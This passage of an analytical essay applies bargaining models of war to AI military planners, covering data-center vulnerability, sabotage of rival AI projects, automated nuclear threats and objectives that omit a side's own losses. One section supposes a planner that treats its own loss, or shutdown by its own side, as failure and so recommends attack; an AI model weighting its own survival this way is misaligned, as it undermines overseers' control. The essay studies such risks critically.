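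On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restart several of its sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). It could not recover data that customers had kept only at those sites. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand.

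In its September notice to customers, which Haranas quotes, AWS said that most had been able to resume operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. A military planner with copies outside the region could presumably have done the same if enough spare computers were available and the links to its forces still worked.

The case is a poor guide to how a much larger AI industry would fare. AWS has only three sites in Bahrain, and both countries are within easy range of Iranian drones. Mueller thinks crippling American AI by physical attack would take far more than a few small strikes. But a planner that serves one command in one region could be about as exposed as the Gulf sites were.

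### When attack becomes the better choice

Suppose that A holds a share x of the prize in peacetime, and that there is a chance h that B will disable A's planner if A waits. Without its planner A would be weaker, and its share would fall to x0. War today, with the planner still working, is worth p1 − c to A, where p1 is its chance of winning now and c is its cost of fighting. Attack is the better choice when

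p1 − c > (1 − h)·x + h·x0

which is the same as

h > (x − (p1 − c)) / (x − x0)

The numerator is what A gives up by going to war when its planner would have survived, and the denominator is what A loses if B disables the planner.

If p1 is 0.6 and c is 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to A. That is less than a peacetime share of 0.5, so A would stay at peace if its planner were safe. But if losing the planner would reduce A's share to 0.2, A should attack once h is above one-third.

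| A's share if it loses the planner (x0) | Attack if h is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.20 | 33% |
| 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.40 | Never |

In the bottom row, backups leave A with 0.4 even if B destroys the main system. Losing its planner is then no worse for A than starting a war, so the pressure disappears however likely the loss is.

This threshold differs from the strike threshold for a surprise attack because B can disable a planner without starting a war, for example with a cyberattack that A cannot trace. So h can be much higher than the chance of war.

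The 0.2 in the example depends on the assumption, also made in the two-period example, that B will make all the demands once A is weaker. If losing its planner would lower A's probability of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.4, fighting would then be worth 0.2 to A, and B would leave it no more. Against such a rival, the backups have to preserve A's full military strength to keep x0 at 0.4. But if B would also lose 0.2 by fighting, a settlement in the middle of the bargaining range would give A 0.4, and A would have no reason to attack even without backups. The pressure to attack therefore depends on what A expects B to demand afterward, as well as on the damage to the computers.

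The value of h also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. A risk of 3 percent a month adds up to 31 percent over a year and passes one-third in the fourteenth month. A planner that compares attacking now with never attacking could therefore recommend war over a small but persistent danger. It would overlook the better option of waiting a month, seeing whether the danger has grown and attacking later if necessary.

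### Comparison with vulnerable missiles

Governments have long faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles in fixed silos, which they must launch on warning or risk losing. The pressure is weaker with a data center, because a missile has left its silo once it is launched, while an AI planner has to keep working through a war in which the enemy has strong reason to attack it. A state that uses its planner in a war may lose it anyway, which makes "use it or lose it" somewhat misleading. If A starts a war and there is an even chance that B will then disable the planner early, A's chance of winning is halfway between 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.5. War is then worth only 0.3 to A, so it should attack only if h is above 67 percent, rather than 33 percent.

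The exception is a war whose outcome depends on the opening attack. If the planner can prepare in advance an attack that destroys the missiles and drones threatening its data centers, A's chance of winning stays at 0.6 and the pressure is as strong as before. This gives a vulnerable state a reason to prefer short, violent plans over cautious ones.

Radar can detect a missile in flight, but a cyberattack or an act of sabotage may come without warning. A planner that wanted to act before losing its links would have to do so on suspicion, perhaps days or weeks ahead, when the evidence is weaker. Fearon points out that hacking also has an effect that favors peace. A state that cannot be sure whether an enemy has already penetrated its systems will have less confidence in any complex operation, which could make both sides slower to start one. An AI planner would be this cautious only if its estimates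 allowed for the chance that its own data or software was compromised.

### Delegated authority and the planner's own survival

A state that expects an enemy to cut its communications can authorize its forces in advance to act without further orders. Fearon mentions that a state could program nuclear weapons before launch on computers with no outside connection, though he considers this dangerous and compares it to *Dr. Strangelove*. For conventional forces, a state could put a smaller copy of the planner on a ship or at a local headquarters. Delegating authority can make peace safer, because forces that can fight without the central system raise x0 and reduce the need to attack early.

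The danger comes from an instruction to attack when contact stops. If accidents cut a link four times a year on average and an enemy has a 2 percent chance of cutting it each year, an attack would cause about one in 200 outages. Waiting several hours would filter out brief faults but not serious accidents. The operator of a damaged site may not help much either, since AWS took months to learn how bad the Gulf damage was. A safer rule would let cut-off forces defend themselves and require separate evidence of an attack before they did anything more.

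The other complication is that an AI planner may count its own loss as a failure of its objective. This could happen if the objective included keeping the planning system available throughout a crisis, or if scoring stopped when the system did, so that nothing its state achieved afterward counted. (A deadline has a similar effect on language models in simulated crises.) Such a planner would set x0 at zero whatever the backups could do. In the example, it would recommend attack whenever h was above 20 percent, even if its state could still expect 0.4 without the planner and so had no reason to attack.

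A human commander may also exaggerate the importance of his own headquarters, but other officers can see him doing it. The error in a planner's objective would be harder to notice, because the recommendation would come with plausible arguments about the enemy. The error could also make the planner treat a shutdown by its own side as another way of losing. No public evidence suggests that any military system has an objective like this, though a designer could create one by accident.

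### Threatening rivals' AI projects

Some strategists want states to use the vulnerability of AI for deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state bids for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by covertly spoiling training runs, then turn to cyberattacks on data centers and, as a last resort, physical strikes on computing and power facilities. Each state would expect this response and so would not make the attempt.

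MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the two work differently. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack before the rival's project succeeds. MAIM therefore doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it. Their main example of an activity worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers.

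Michael Mazarr of RAND, who wrote *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks MAIM would make war more likely. In his view, the Cold War was stable because each side could retaliate after a first strike, while MAIM makes striking first a standing policy. Each government would watch the other's laboratories for an ill-defined moment of danger, in what he and two colleagues called a "hair-trigger" balance. Each state would also have a reason to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before its rivals acted, it could block their attack.

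A threat to sabotage A's AI raises h in the formula. If h rises from 10 to 40 percent, it crosses the one-third threshold, and a state that would have kept the peace does better to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that their threat is conditional, since A can lower h again by giving up its bid for dominance. That reply works only if B would attack nothing else. When the same data centers train new models and run the armed forces' planner, a strike on the training project would disable the planner too, and A could not be sure which of them B was targeting.

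Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection is in tension with his worry about a hair trigger, since a state has little reason to fear losing its AI if its rival can't cripple it. The two objections are compatible if governments overestimate the threat, or if an attack on a few critical sites could do most of the damage.

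Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them with or without a doctrine, so it would be better to agree on warning steps and inspections. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. This is the best argument for the proposal, because although a vulnerable AI project gives its owner a reason to act before losing it, the vulnerability also lets rivals stop the project without going to war.

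It is hard to say which effect is stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but that precedent is not very reassuring now that the United States and Iran have fought a large war. Unlike Iran, both leading AI powers also have nuclear weapons they could use to respond to sabotage.

### Remedies

Mueller groups ways to discourage attacks on AI into three broad approaches. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack less likely to succeed, "threaten and respond" worsens the consequences for the attacker, and "reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive to the rival.

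Protection includes active defenses, hiding facilities, hardening them and dispersing them. Dispersal can bring h below the threshold of one-third. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that B will attack A's AI, and that an attack destroys any given site with probability 0.7. With one site, h is 35 percent. With two sites, either of which is sufficient on its own, h falls to about 25 percent, and with three it falls to 17 percent. These figures assume that the sites fail independently, but in Bahrain the damage affected several zones at once, and a cyberattack could disable every site that uses the same software.

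Dispersal lowers h, while backups that still work after an attack raise x0. Raising x0 is the safer goal because a state can check what it could do without its main planner by switching it off in an exercise, but can only guess at the chance that an enemy will attack.

Protection is difficult because a state has to pay for most of it in advance, and private companies own most American AI facilities. Mueller expects firms to resist measures that make them less efficient. He also warns that protecting only some targets may achieve little, since an attacker can choose the ones left exposed. The "preempt" part of the approach, which means destroying the rival's means of attack first, would mean giving in to the pressure to use the infrastructure before losing it.

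Threats of retaliation cost less, but they deter large attacks better than small ones. Few governments would expect a nuclear response to a mysterious fire at a data center. A threat to respond in kind may also fail, because a state losing the AI race might willingly give up its own weaker program to destroy a stronger one. Threats also do little once a war has begun for other reasons. Iran was already at war with the United States when it struck the Gulf sites, and Mueller notes that a war over Taiwan could also make AI facilities a target.

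The United States could reassure China by leaving its AI open to attack, so that China could stop an American bid for dominance, but American planners would then fear losing their systems. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr favors hardening and dispersal, combined with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI.

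A state might avoid some of this conflict by protecting its war planner and leaving its largest training sites exposed. The planner needs much less computing power, so the state could more easily duplicate it or put it underground. Rivals could still attack the training sites to stop a bid for superintelligence, and the state would not have to fear losing its ability to plan a defense. The arrangement requires separate facilities and a rival that can tell them apart, perhaps through inspections. It could fail if the protected sites grew large enough to train advanced models. Governments in exposed places may not wait for such an arrangement. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Emirates are already considering underground data centers.

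Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a broader policy on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterward instead of launching on warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race to AGI. Their strategy does not aim to win that race or slow it down. It addresses the use-it-or-lose-it problem well, since a state that can keep going after losing part of its AI has less reason to act in haste.

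The cheapest backup may be officers who can still plan a campaign without AI. They would be slower, and if A had to rely on them, its share might fall below 0.4, but a cyberattack on the AI planner would leave their skills intact. Armed forces would have to keep training them for work that the AI does faster, and budget offices tend to cut that kind of expense.

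## Adversaries believed to be irrational

Backups and hardened sites discourage an attack by reducing what the enemy can gain from it, so they do not deter an enemy who would attack whatever the consequences. An irrational type is an opponent who would do so, or who others believe would. Such opponents are probably rare, but the fear of facing one can lead rational states to attack each other.

### What officials mean by a madman

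Officials call leaders "mad" for very different kinds of behavior. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019) distinguishes leaders who fail to weigh consequences from those who weigh them carefully but have unusual preferences. Threats may have no effect on a leader who acts on rage or delusion. A leader who considers hundreds of thousands of deaths a minor loss still responds to threats and offers, but they have to be larger.

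In the running example, B will let A have up to 0.75 of the prize. If B's leader does not mind the costs of war at all, B's limit falls to 0.60, which is A's chance of winning. The bargaining range is then only half as wide, from 0.45 to 0.60, but a deal is still possible. The range disappears only if B's leader values the fighting itself at 0.15 or more.

McManus also asks whether a leader seems mad about one issue or about everything. This matters because a threat works only if the target believes that giving in will keep it safe. Suppose an attack by B would lower A's payoff by 0.50, and A could try to placate B with a concession that lowers it by 0.10. If the concession cuts the chance of attack from 40 percent to 5 percent, it reduces A's expected loss from an attack by 0.175 and is worth making. If B attacks largely on impulse, so that the chance falls only to 30 percent, the reduction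 is 0.05, which is less than the 0.10 A gives up.

British leaders in 1938 thought Hitler was fanatical about uniting the German people, but they hoped that he wanted nothing more. Giving him the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, therefore looked like a way to secure peace. The George W. Bush administration thought Saddam Hussein's ambitions had no such limit. He readmitted weapons inspectors in late 2002, but this did not reassure the administration enough to prevent the invasion.

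### Pretending to be mad

A rational leader can gain from seeming mad. If A believes that B's leader doesn't mind the costs of war, A will ask for 0.60 of the prize instead of 0.75, so B's leader can gain 0.15 without a fight by creating this impression falsely. Schelling and Ellsberg both described the tactic around 1960, though Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant his account as a warning about America's enemies. President Nixon named the tactic the "Madman Theory". He wanted North Vietnam to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war".

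The tactic can also frighten an opponent into attacking. Suppose 2 percent of hostile leaders are irrational, and all of them make wild threats, as do 20 percent of the rational ones. A leader who makes wild threats then has a 9 percent chance of being irrational. A planner with a strike threshold of 33 percent should wait, but one with a threshold of 5 percent should attack, even though the leader is probably bluffing.

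As more leaders copy the tactic, it becomes less convincing. If half of all rational hostile leaders made wild threats, such a threat would raise the estimated chance that a leader is irrational only from 2 percent to 4. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), President Trump now does openly and regularly what Nixon did selectively and in secret. An opponent who knows that a leader favors the tactic has good reason to discount it.

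There is little evidence that appearing irrational helps a leader. McManus (2021), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. Such a reputation rarely helped in a crisis, and it made deterrence more likely to fail. Earlier research that McManus reviews found that neither Nixon nor Khrushchev persuaded opponents that he was mad enough to carry out a nuclear threat.

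### How a few irrational opponents can undo restraint

Suppose A knows little about B's government. There is a 1 percent chance that B will attack regardless. Otherwise B is rational and attacks only if it thinks the chance that A will attack is above its strike threshold. A considers every threshold from 0 to 50 percent equally likely. B is just as unsure about A.

Each side begins with a 1 percent chance of being attacked. A rational government will attack if its threshold is below 1 percent, and one in fifty governments has a threshold that low. Including them brings the chance of attack to about 3 percent. Now governments with thresholds below 3 percent should attack too, which brings the chance to 7 percent, and so on.

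| Round of reasoning | Chance of attack, thresholds from 0 to 50% | Chance of attack, thresholds from 20% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 7% | 1% |
| 3 | 15% | 1% |
| 4 | 30% | 1% |
| 5 | 60% | 1% |
| 6 | 100% | 1% |

With thresholds from 0 to 50 percent, every government ends up attacking, although 99 percent of them would have preferred peace. With thresholds from 20 to 70 percent, nobody reacts to a 1 percent risk, so the chain never starts. It would start only if the chance of meeting an irrational government were above 20 percent. (Peace is still not guaranteed, because governments that expected an attack for some other reason would strike.) The number of irrational governments therefore matters less than whether some rational ones are nervous enough to react to them. With thresholds from 0 to 50 percent, even one irrational government in a million would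 be enough to start the chain, though it would take about twenty rounds.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, work this out for two governments that decide simultaneously whether to build a new weapon. A government without the weapon loses d if its rival has it. Building costs c, and each government knows only its own c. Being the only one to have the weapon brings a small gain, μ. A government whose c is below μ will build whatever its rival does. If d is 10, μ is 0.05 and c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5, these governments make up 1 percent of the total. The thresholds of the others are spread almost evenly from 0 to 50 percent, as in the table.

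Baliga and Sjöström prove that every government will build, however small μ is, if for every probability t, the share of governments with a threshold below t is at least t. This condition holds when thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 50 percent. For example, 20 percent of governments then have a threshold below 10 percent. The condition fails when thresholds run from 20 to 70 percent, because no government has a threshold below 10 percent.

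Schelling found that fear does not build up by degrees between players who calculate correctly, but he assumed that they knew each other's thresholds. If thresholds differ and are private, fear can build up this way.

### Stopping the chain

The chain requires each side to be uncertain about the other's threshold. If everyone knows that A's threshold is high, B has no reason to fear a nervous A, and peace is possible even if B's threshold stays secret.

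Talking can also help, even though every government has a reason to sound peaceful because it wants its rival to disarm. In the solution Baliga and Sjöström describe, each government calls itself a hawk or a dove before deciding whether to build weapons. Ordinary governments, which make up the great majority, call themselves doves. So do the most aggressive governments, which hope the rival will stay unarmed. Only moderately tough governments call themselves hawks, because they care most about making the same choice as the rival. If both sides say "hawk", neither builds. If the messages differ, both build. If both say "dove", the ordinary governments do not build.

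This works because the moderately tough governments have separated themselves from the doves. An ordinary government that meets a dove still runs a small risk of being deceived, but it no longer has to worry about the nervous governments that would have continued the chain. When the most aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

Baliga and Sjöström think the model can also describe decisions to start a war, but their result about talking does not apply if striking first brings a large advantage. A government that would attack a peaceful rival gains nothing from learning that the rival is peaceful. Where that advantage is not large, the result supports Fearon's view that two governments that both prefer peace should be able to overcome their mutual fear by talking.

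### Uncertainty without irrational opponents

A related result holds even when governments are rational. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two groups that repeatedly choose between peace and attack. If both know exactly what peace is worth, it can last as long as neither gains by attacking a peaceful rival. The paper then gives each group a slightly different estimate of the value of peace. A group whose estimate leaves it almost indifferent between peace and attack cannot rule out that its rival's estimate slightly favors attack, and a group with a somewhat higher estimate has to take that doubt into account.

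When each side knows how the other sees things, peace requires only that R, the value of peace, exceed F, the value of attacking a peaceful rival. If there is slight uncertainty about this and both sides have the same payoffs, R − F must also exceed M − S, the loss from waiting when the rival attacks, which is equivalent to a strike threshold above 50 percent. In the earlier example, where the threshold was one-third, peace was possible but would not survive even a small amount of this uncertainty.

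This seems too strong as a prediction about governments. Pre-emptive wars have been very rare, so either most thresholds have been above 50 percent or governments do not reason this way. The result is more useful for comparing weapons. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that when both sides see things the same way, adding weapons equally to both always strengthens deterrence, because it makes war worse for the attacker. Under uncertainty, more weapons can make peace harder to keep if they hurt the side attacked first much more than the attacker. Extremely destructive weapons still deter, since striking first hardly helps when both sides will be ruined. On this view, AI-enabled cyberattacks that crippled an enemy without exposing the attacker to ruin would be more dangerous to peace than a larger nuclear arsenal.

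Unequal strength can also help keep the peace, because a much stronger state has little to fear from a surprise attack and a much weaker one has little to gain by launching one. But the weaker state still needs enough weapons to deter an attack, and a decisive lead in AI could remove that deterrent.

### When fear makes a state cautious

In every case so far, fear has made attack more attractive. In a game of chicken, fear makes attack less attractive, because a driver who thinks the other car will not swerve has a strong reason to swerve.

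Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, examine when each pattern applies. Two states each decide whether to seize part of a disputed territory. If only one does, the other can concede or fight, and if both do, there is a war. Suppose the states are equally strong, and moving first raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. If war does each side damage equal to 0.05 of the territory's value, a state that waits while its rival moves can expect 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 from fighting back, so its rival will leave it no more than that. Moving at the same time as the rival would give it an expected 0.45, so fear of the rival is a reason to move. But if the damage is 0.60, moving at the same time is worth −0.10, and the state does better to wait and concede everything.

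A large first-mover advantage also makes it more tempting to challenge a peaceful rival, which works against this pattern. Baliga and Sjöström show that fear has the stronger effect if each additional piece of territory is worth less than the one before, because losing land then hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. If the prize is worth much more whole than divided, as might be true in a race for superintelligence, greed is the stronger motive, and a state is more likely to hold back when it expects its rival to move.

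A rival can also exploit caution. In the same example, raising the cost of war at first increases the chance of conflict, because each state expects the other to give up more to avoid a fight. The chance of conflict falls only once the cost is above 0.20.

The argument so far assumes that a state can avoid war by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if states fear a surprise attack that leads straight to war, they could attack out of fear even when war would be very damaging. A rival's recklessness is a reason for an AI planner to avoid provoking it when the rival is demanding a province, but a reason to strike first when the rival may be about to destroy the planner's missiles. The planner therefore has to work out which situation it is in.

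### When the opponent is an AI

A government can judge a foreign leader from years of speeches and decisions. It has much less evidence about a rival's AI planner, which may be new and may change with an update. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that even a state's own people may not understand how an opaque machine-learning system makes decisions. The more uncertain a government is about the rival's threshold, the more likely it is that the possible thresholds include some close to zero, as the chain requires.

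AI planners may also follow a chain of reasoning further than people do. A general staff that stopped after two rounds would put the chance of attack at 7 percent, below its 20 percent threshold for attacking, and would wait. A planner that followed the argument to the end would put the chance at 100 percent and attack. If its opponent was a government that also stopped after two rounds, the planner would have started an unnecessary war. If its opponent was another AI planner reasoning in the same way, its forecast would have been correct, but both sides would have been better off with planners that stopped sooner.

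A third change concerns the credibility of threats. A leader who threatens nuclear war against a nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation can solve this problem for the side making the threat, since a computer takes no account of the consequences unless someone programs it to. A perfectly rational leader could then make a threat that would be carried out despite any later appeal to reason.

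*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested the idea. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch; in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. The first survey had 800 British citizens. The second had about 1,060 and used less dramatic wording. The third had 117 members of the UK Parliament, who read both versions of the explicit threat.

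In the first survey, automation raised by about 12 percentage points the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line. The share of people strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 11 to 20 percent. The second survey again found that automation made the threat more believable, but automation's effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

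Members of Parliament were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. This result is more puzzling, because they hardly found the automated threat more believable.

| Average estimate by members of Parliament | Putin decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake if it does not | 26.3% | 28.2% |

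Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members were less sure of their estimate for the automated system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and that this uncertainty made them prefer to avoid the worst outcome. Members may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

The second row of the table points to a weakness in such threats. Members thought that staying behind the line would reduce the chance of nuclear use only from 39 percent to 28. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident may encourage the target to back down. That seems right if backing down ends the crisis and the machine is then switched off. But if the machine stays on, the target remains in danger whatever it does and has a reason to try to destroy the machine.

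The surveys probably overstate what a state could achieve in practice. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would have to wonder whether the other side was bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz expect verification to be extremely difficult, because no state wants to reveal code in which an enemy might find a flaw. They also describe the effects, 9 to 13 percentage points, as meaningful but modest. An AI could try to seem mad without an automated system like the one in the surveys, and Google's Gemini has used unpredictability this way in simulated crises.

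### Leaders who turned out to be deterrable

The main reply to this is that leaders whom others called irrational have often responded to threats, as Khrushchev did. In 1956 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told colleagues that Khrushchev was often drunk and capable of acting without thinking about the consequences. In November 1958 Khrushchev threatened to end Western military access to West Berlin within six months. The United States refused to give way, and by September 1959 he had dropped the ultimatum.

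A 2002 British intelligence profile, quoted by McManus, called Saddam Hussein "a judicious political calculator". American intelligence reports from the Clinton years noted that threats had deterred him before. The Bush administration nevertheless concluded that he could not be deterred from using weapons of mass destruction, and invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons programs that were no longer active. President Reagan called Muammar al-Qaddafi of Libya a "mad dog", and in 1986 American aircraft bombed a compound that included Qaddafi's home. In the early 2000s Qaddafi gave up terrorism and his weapons programs.

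McManus chose these cases to illustrate types of perceived madness, so they cannot show how often such leaders can be deterred. The British leaders who hoped that Hitler's ambitions were limited made the opposite mistake. But he too was pursuing aims, and they misjudged what those aims were. An AI planner should therefore keep its estimate of how much a leader wants separate from its estimate of whether the leader responds to threats. If its data came mainly from officials' descriptions of their enemies, it could easily confuse the two.

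Another reply is that a reckless enemy is dangerous to provoke. British officials who met Khrushchev in 1959 feared a wild emotional reaction and wanted to offer concessions over Berlin. The United States stood firm but did not attack the Soviet Union, though it later attacked Libya and Iraq, neither of which could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

The strike threshold helps explain the difference. In the earlier example, a secure second strike raised the threshold to 98 percent, because even an irrational enemy can retaliate. A planner facing such an enemy should wait unless it is almost certain that an attack is coming, and suspecting that the enemy is irrational cannot justify that much certainty. If the planner thinks it can disarm the enemy, its threshold may be only 5 percent, and a few wild speeches could be enough for it to recommend an attack.

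## Objectives that leave out the planner's own losses

Leaders who do not mind their own side's losses in war are probably rare, but an AI planner can behave like one if its scoring rule leaves those losses out. Such a planner can still estimate the odds correctly and respond to threats against anything its objective includes.

### The cost weight

Let the cost weight, w, measure how heavily a planner's objective counts its own side's losses, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully counted). Let b be the bonus that the objective gives for each unit of loss the enemy suffers. In the bargaining model, war is then worth p − wA·cA + bA·cB to A's planner, which accepts any share of at least that much. War is worth 1 − p − wB·cB + bB·cA to B's planner, which concedes any share up to p + wB·cB − bB·cA. Subtracting the first limit from the second gives the width of the bargaining range:

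(wA − bB)·cA + (wB − bA)·cB

If both planners count their own losses in full and get no bonus, the width is cA + cB, as in Fearon's original model. The table applies the formula to the running example, in which A has a 60 percent chance of winning and war costs each side 0.15.

| Scoring rule | A needs at least | B concedes at most | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count their own losses (w = 1, b = 0) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
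| Only A ignores its own losses | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Both ignore their own losses (w = 0, b = 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Zero-sum scoring (w = 1, b = 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both ignore their own losses and count half the enemy's as a gain (w = 0, b = 0.5) | 0.675 | 0.525 | −0.15 |

When only A's planner ignores its own side's losses, peace is still possible because B's planner still counts B's losses. But A's planner will reject every offer between 0.45 and 0.60, although each would leave A better off than war. When both planners ignore their losses, the only settlement left is the one that divides the stakes according to each side's chance of winning, and neither planner prefers it to war. If each also overrates its own chances by one percentage point, no settlement is acceptable to both.

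Zero-sum scoring has the same effect, even though it counts each side's losses in full, because an enemy loss of 0.15 cancels the planner's own loss of 0.15 in its score. If the losses are unequal, the only settlement both planners would accept favors the side that can do more damage. If a war would cost A 0.05 and B 0.25, A's planner would demand 0.80 of the prize.

In the last row, both planners prefer war to any division of the prize. This can happen even if B's planner is ordinary. If A's planner ignores A's losses and counts all of B's as a gain, it demands 0.75 of the prize, which is the most B will concede. If it gives B's losses any more weight than that, no division is acceptable to both sides.

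A planner can also recommend a needless war when it leaves out only some of A's losses. If it counts a fraction w of them, it prefers war to keeping A's present share x when w is below (p − x)/cA. If A holds half the prize, this threshold is two-thirds, so a planner that counts 60 percent of A's losses will recommend war.

For the most destructive wars, however, counting even a small part of the losses may be enough to deter an attack. If A's losses from nuclear retaliation would be five times the value of the prize, a planner that gives these losses a weight of 0.1 would count them as half the prize's value and wait. A planner that gives them a weight of zero would attack as readily as if B had no nuclear weapons, unless retaliation would also reduce A's chance of winning.

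### What gets left out

War kills and wounds a state's soldiers and civilians and damages its economy, alliances and reputation. Afterward, the state has debts to repay, veterans to care for and perhaps a hostile country to occupy. A simulation can easily count dead and wounded soldiers, but most of the other losses occur off the map or after the game ends.

Suppose A's cost of 0.15 consists of 0.06 for soldiers, 0.02 for civilians, 0.03 for the economy, 0.02 for allies and reputation, and 0.02 for the years after the war. A planner that counts only soldiers has a cost weight of 0.4. It values war at 0.54 when the true value is 0.45, so it recommends attack to a state that holds 0.50.

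A planner may still protect something its objective omits if it needs that thing to win. It will conserve soldiers for tomorrow's battle and avoid offending an ally whose airfields it uses. This protection ends when the planner no longer needs them, so it is weakest near the end of the scoring period. It also does little for civilians who contribute nothing to the campaign.

Language models usually get their objectives in prose, and the wording can matter a great deal. League and Dawson (2026) found this in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* when they gave one side an explicit war aim. A model can also leave out a consideration that its instructions cover. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had twenty models write the analysis that a military staff does at the start of planning. They graded the results against 1,257 requirements that experts wrote for ten invented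 crises. The best model met 62 percent of them. When models failed to include something required, they omitted it outright about 60 percent of the time and made an incorrect or unsupported statement less than 2 percent of the time. Models met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those they had to infer.

In one of these omissions, a brief by Claude Opus 5 on a crisis over Cuba mentioned only "willing regional partners", although the documents named seven partner governments. The benchmark covers every kind of omission, not just losses. It limited briefs to 3,000 words, and models scored higher without the limit, so some omissions may reflect a lack of space. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so the results do not show whether officers would leave out less.

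### Why omitted losses can grow

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show how a planner whose objective leaves out a loss can make that loss as large as possible. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so having more of one attribute eventually means having less of another. They prove that if the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the machine could improve its score by reducing it further, so it would not have finished.

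Suppose a state divides 100 units of effort between gaining territory and preserving everything else, including its army and economy. The value of each is the square root of the units put into it, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. The state starts with 10 units in territory, and its planner's score counts only territory.

| Territory | Everything else | Planner's score | Value to the state |
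|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The planner's score rises throughout. The state also benefits until the division is equal, which makes the flaw in the objective hard to notice. By the end, however, the state is worse off than when it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm from driving an unmentioned attribute to its minimum can grow without limit under two conditions, though they acknowledge that doing so is not always harmful. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when returns diminish, as in the example. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. A long war plausibly meets both conditions, since the tenth province is usually worth less than the first and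 a country can lose nearly everything.

The theorem also assumes that the planner can score higher on its objective by sacrificing things the objective omits. Where sparing civilians doesn't lower the planner's score, it has no reason to harm them, but also no reason to protect them. The theorem further assumes a machine that keeps optimizing until it can improve no further. Officers who choose from a short list of plans stop the optimization much earlier, so the theorem is more a warning about capable planners with wide authority than a description of present ones.

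### Leaders who do not pay for their wars

Governments run by people have a similar problem. If a leader personally receives a share g of a war's gains and bears a share s of its costs, war is worth g·p − s·c to him and a settlement is worth g·x. Dividing by g shows that he acts as if his cost weight were s/g. A leader who gets 10 percent of the gains and bears 2 percent of the costs has a cost weight of 0.2.

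In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli call a leader biased if he has more to gain from war, relative to what he risks, than his country as a whole. Some payment from one country to the other can prevent war if neither leader is biased and both sides will keep agreements, but no payment can if the bias on one or both sides is strong enough. This result is stronger than the cost weight alone would produce, because a biased leader also discounts what his country would lose in defeat.

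Jackson and Morelli also find that a country may choose a biased leader because he can get better terms, as can a leader who seems not to mind the costs of war. A government could leave losses out of its planner's objective for the same reason, though it would have to convince its rival that it had done so. If the rival did the same, only one settlement would be acceptable to both governments, with no room for error.

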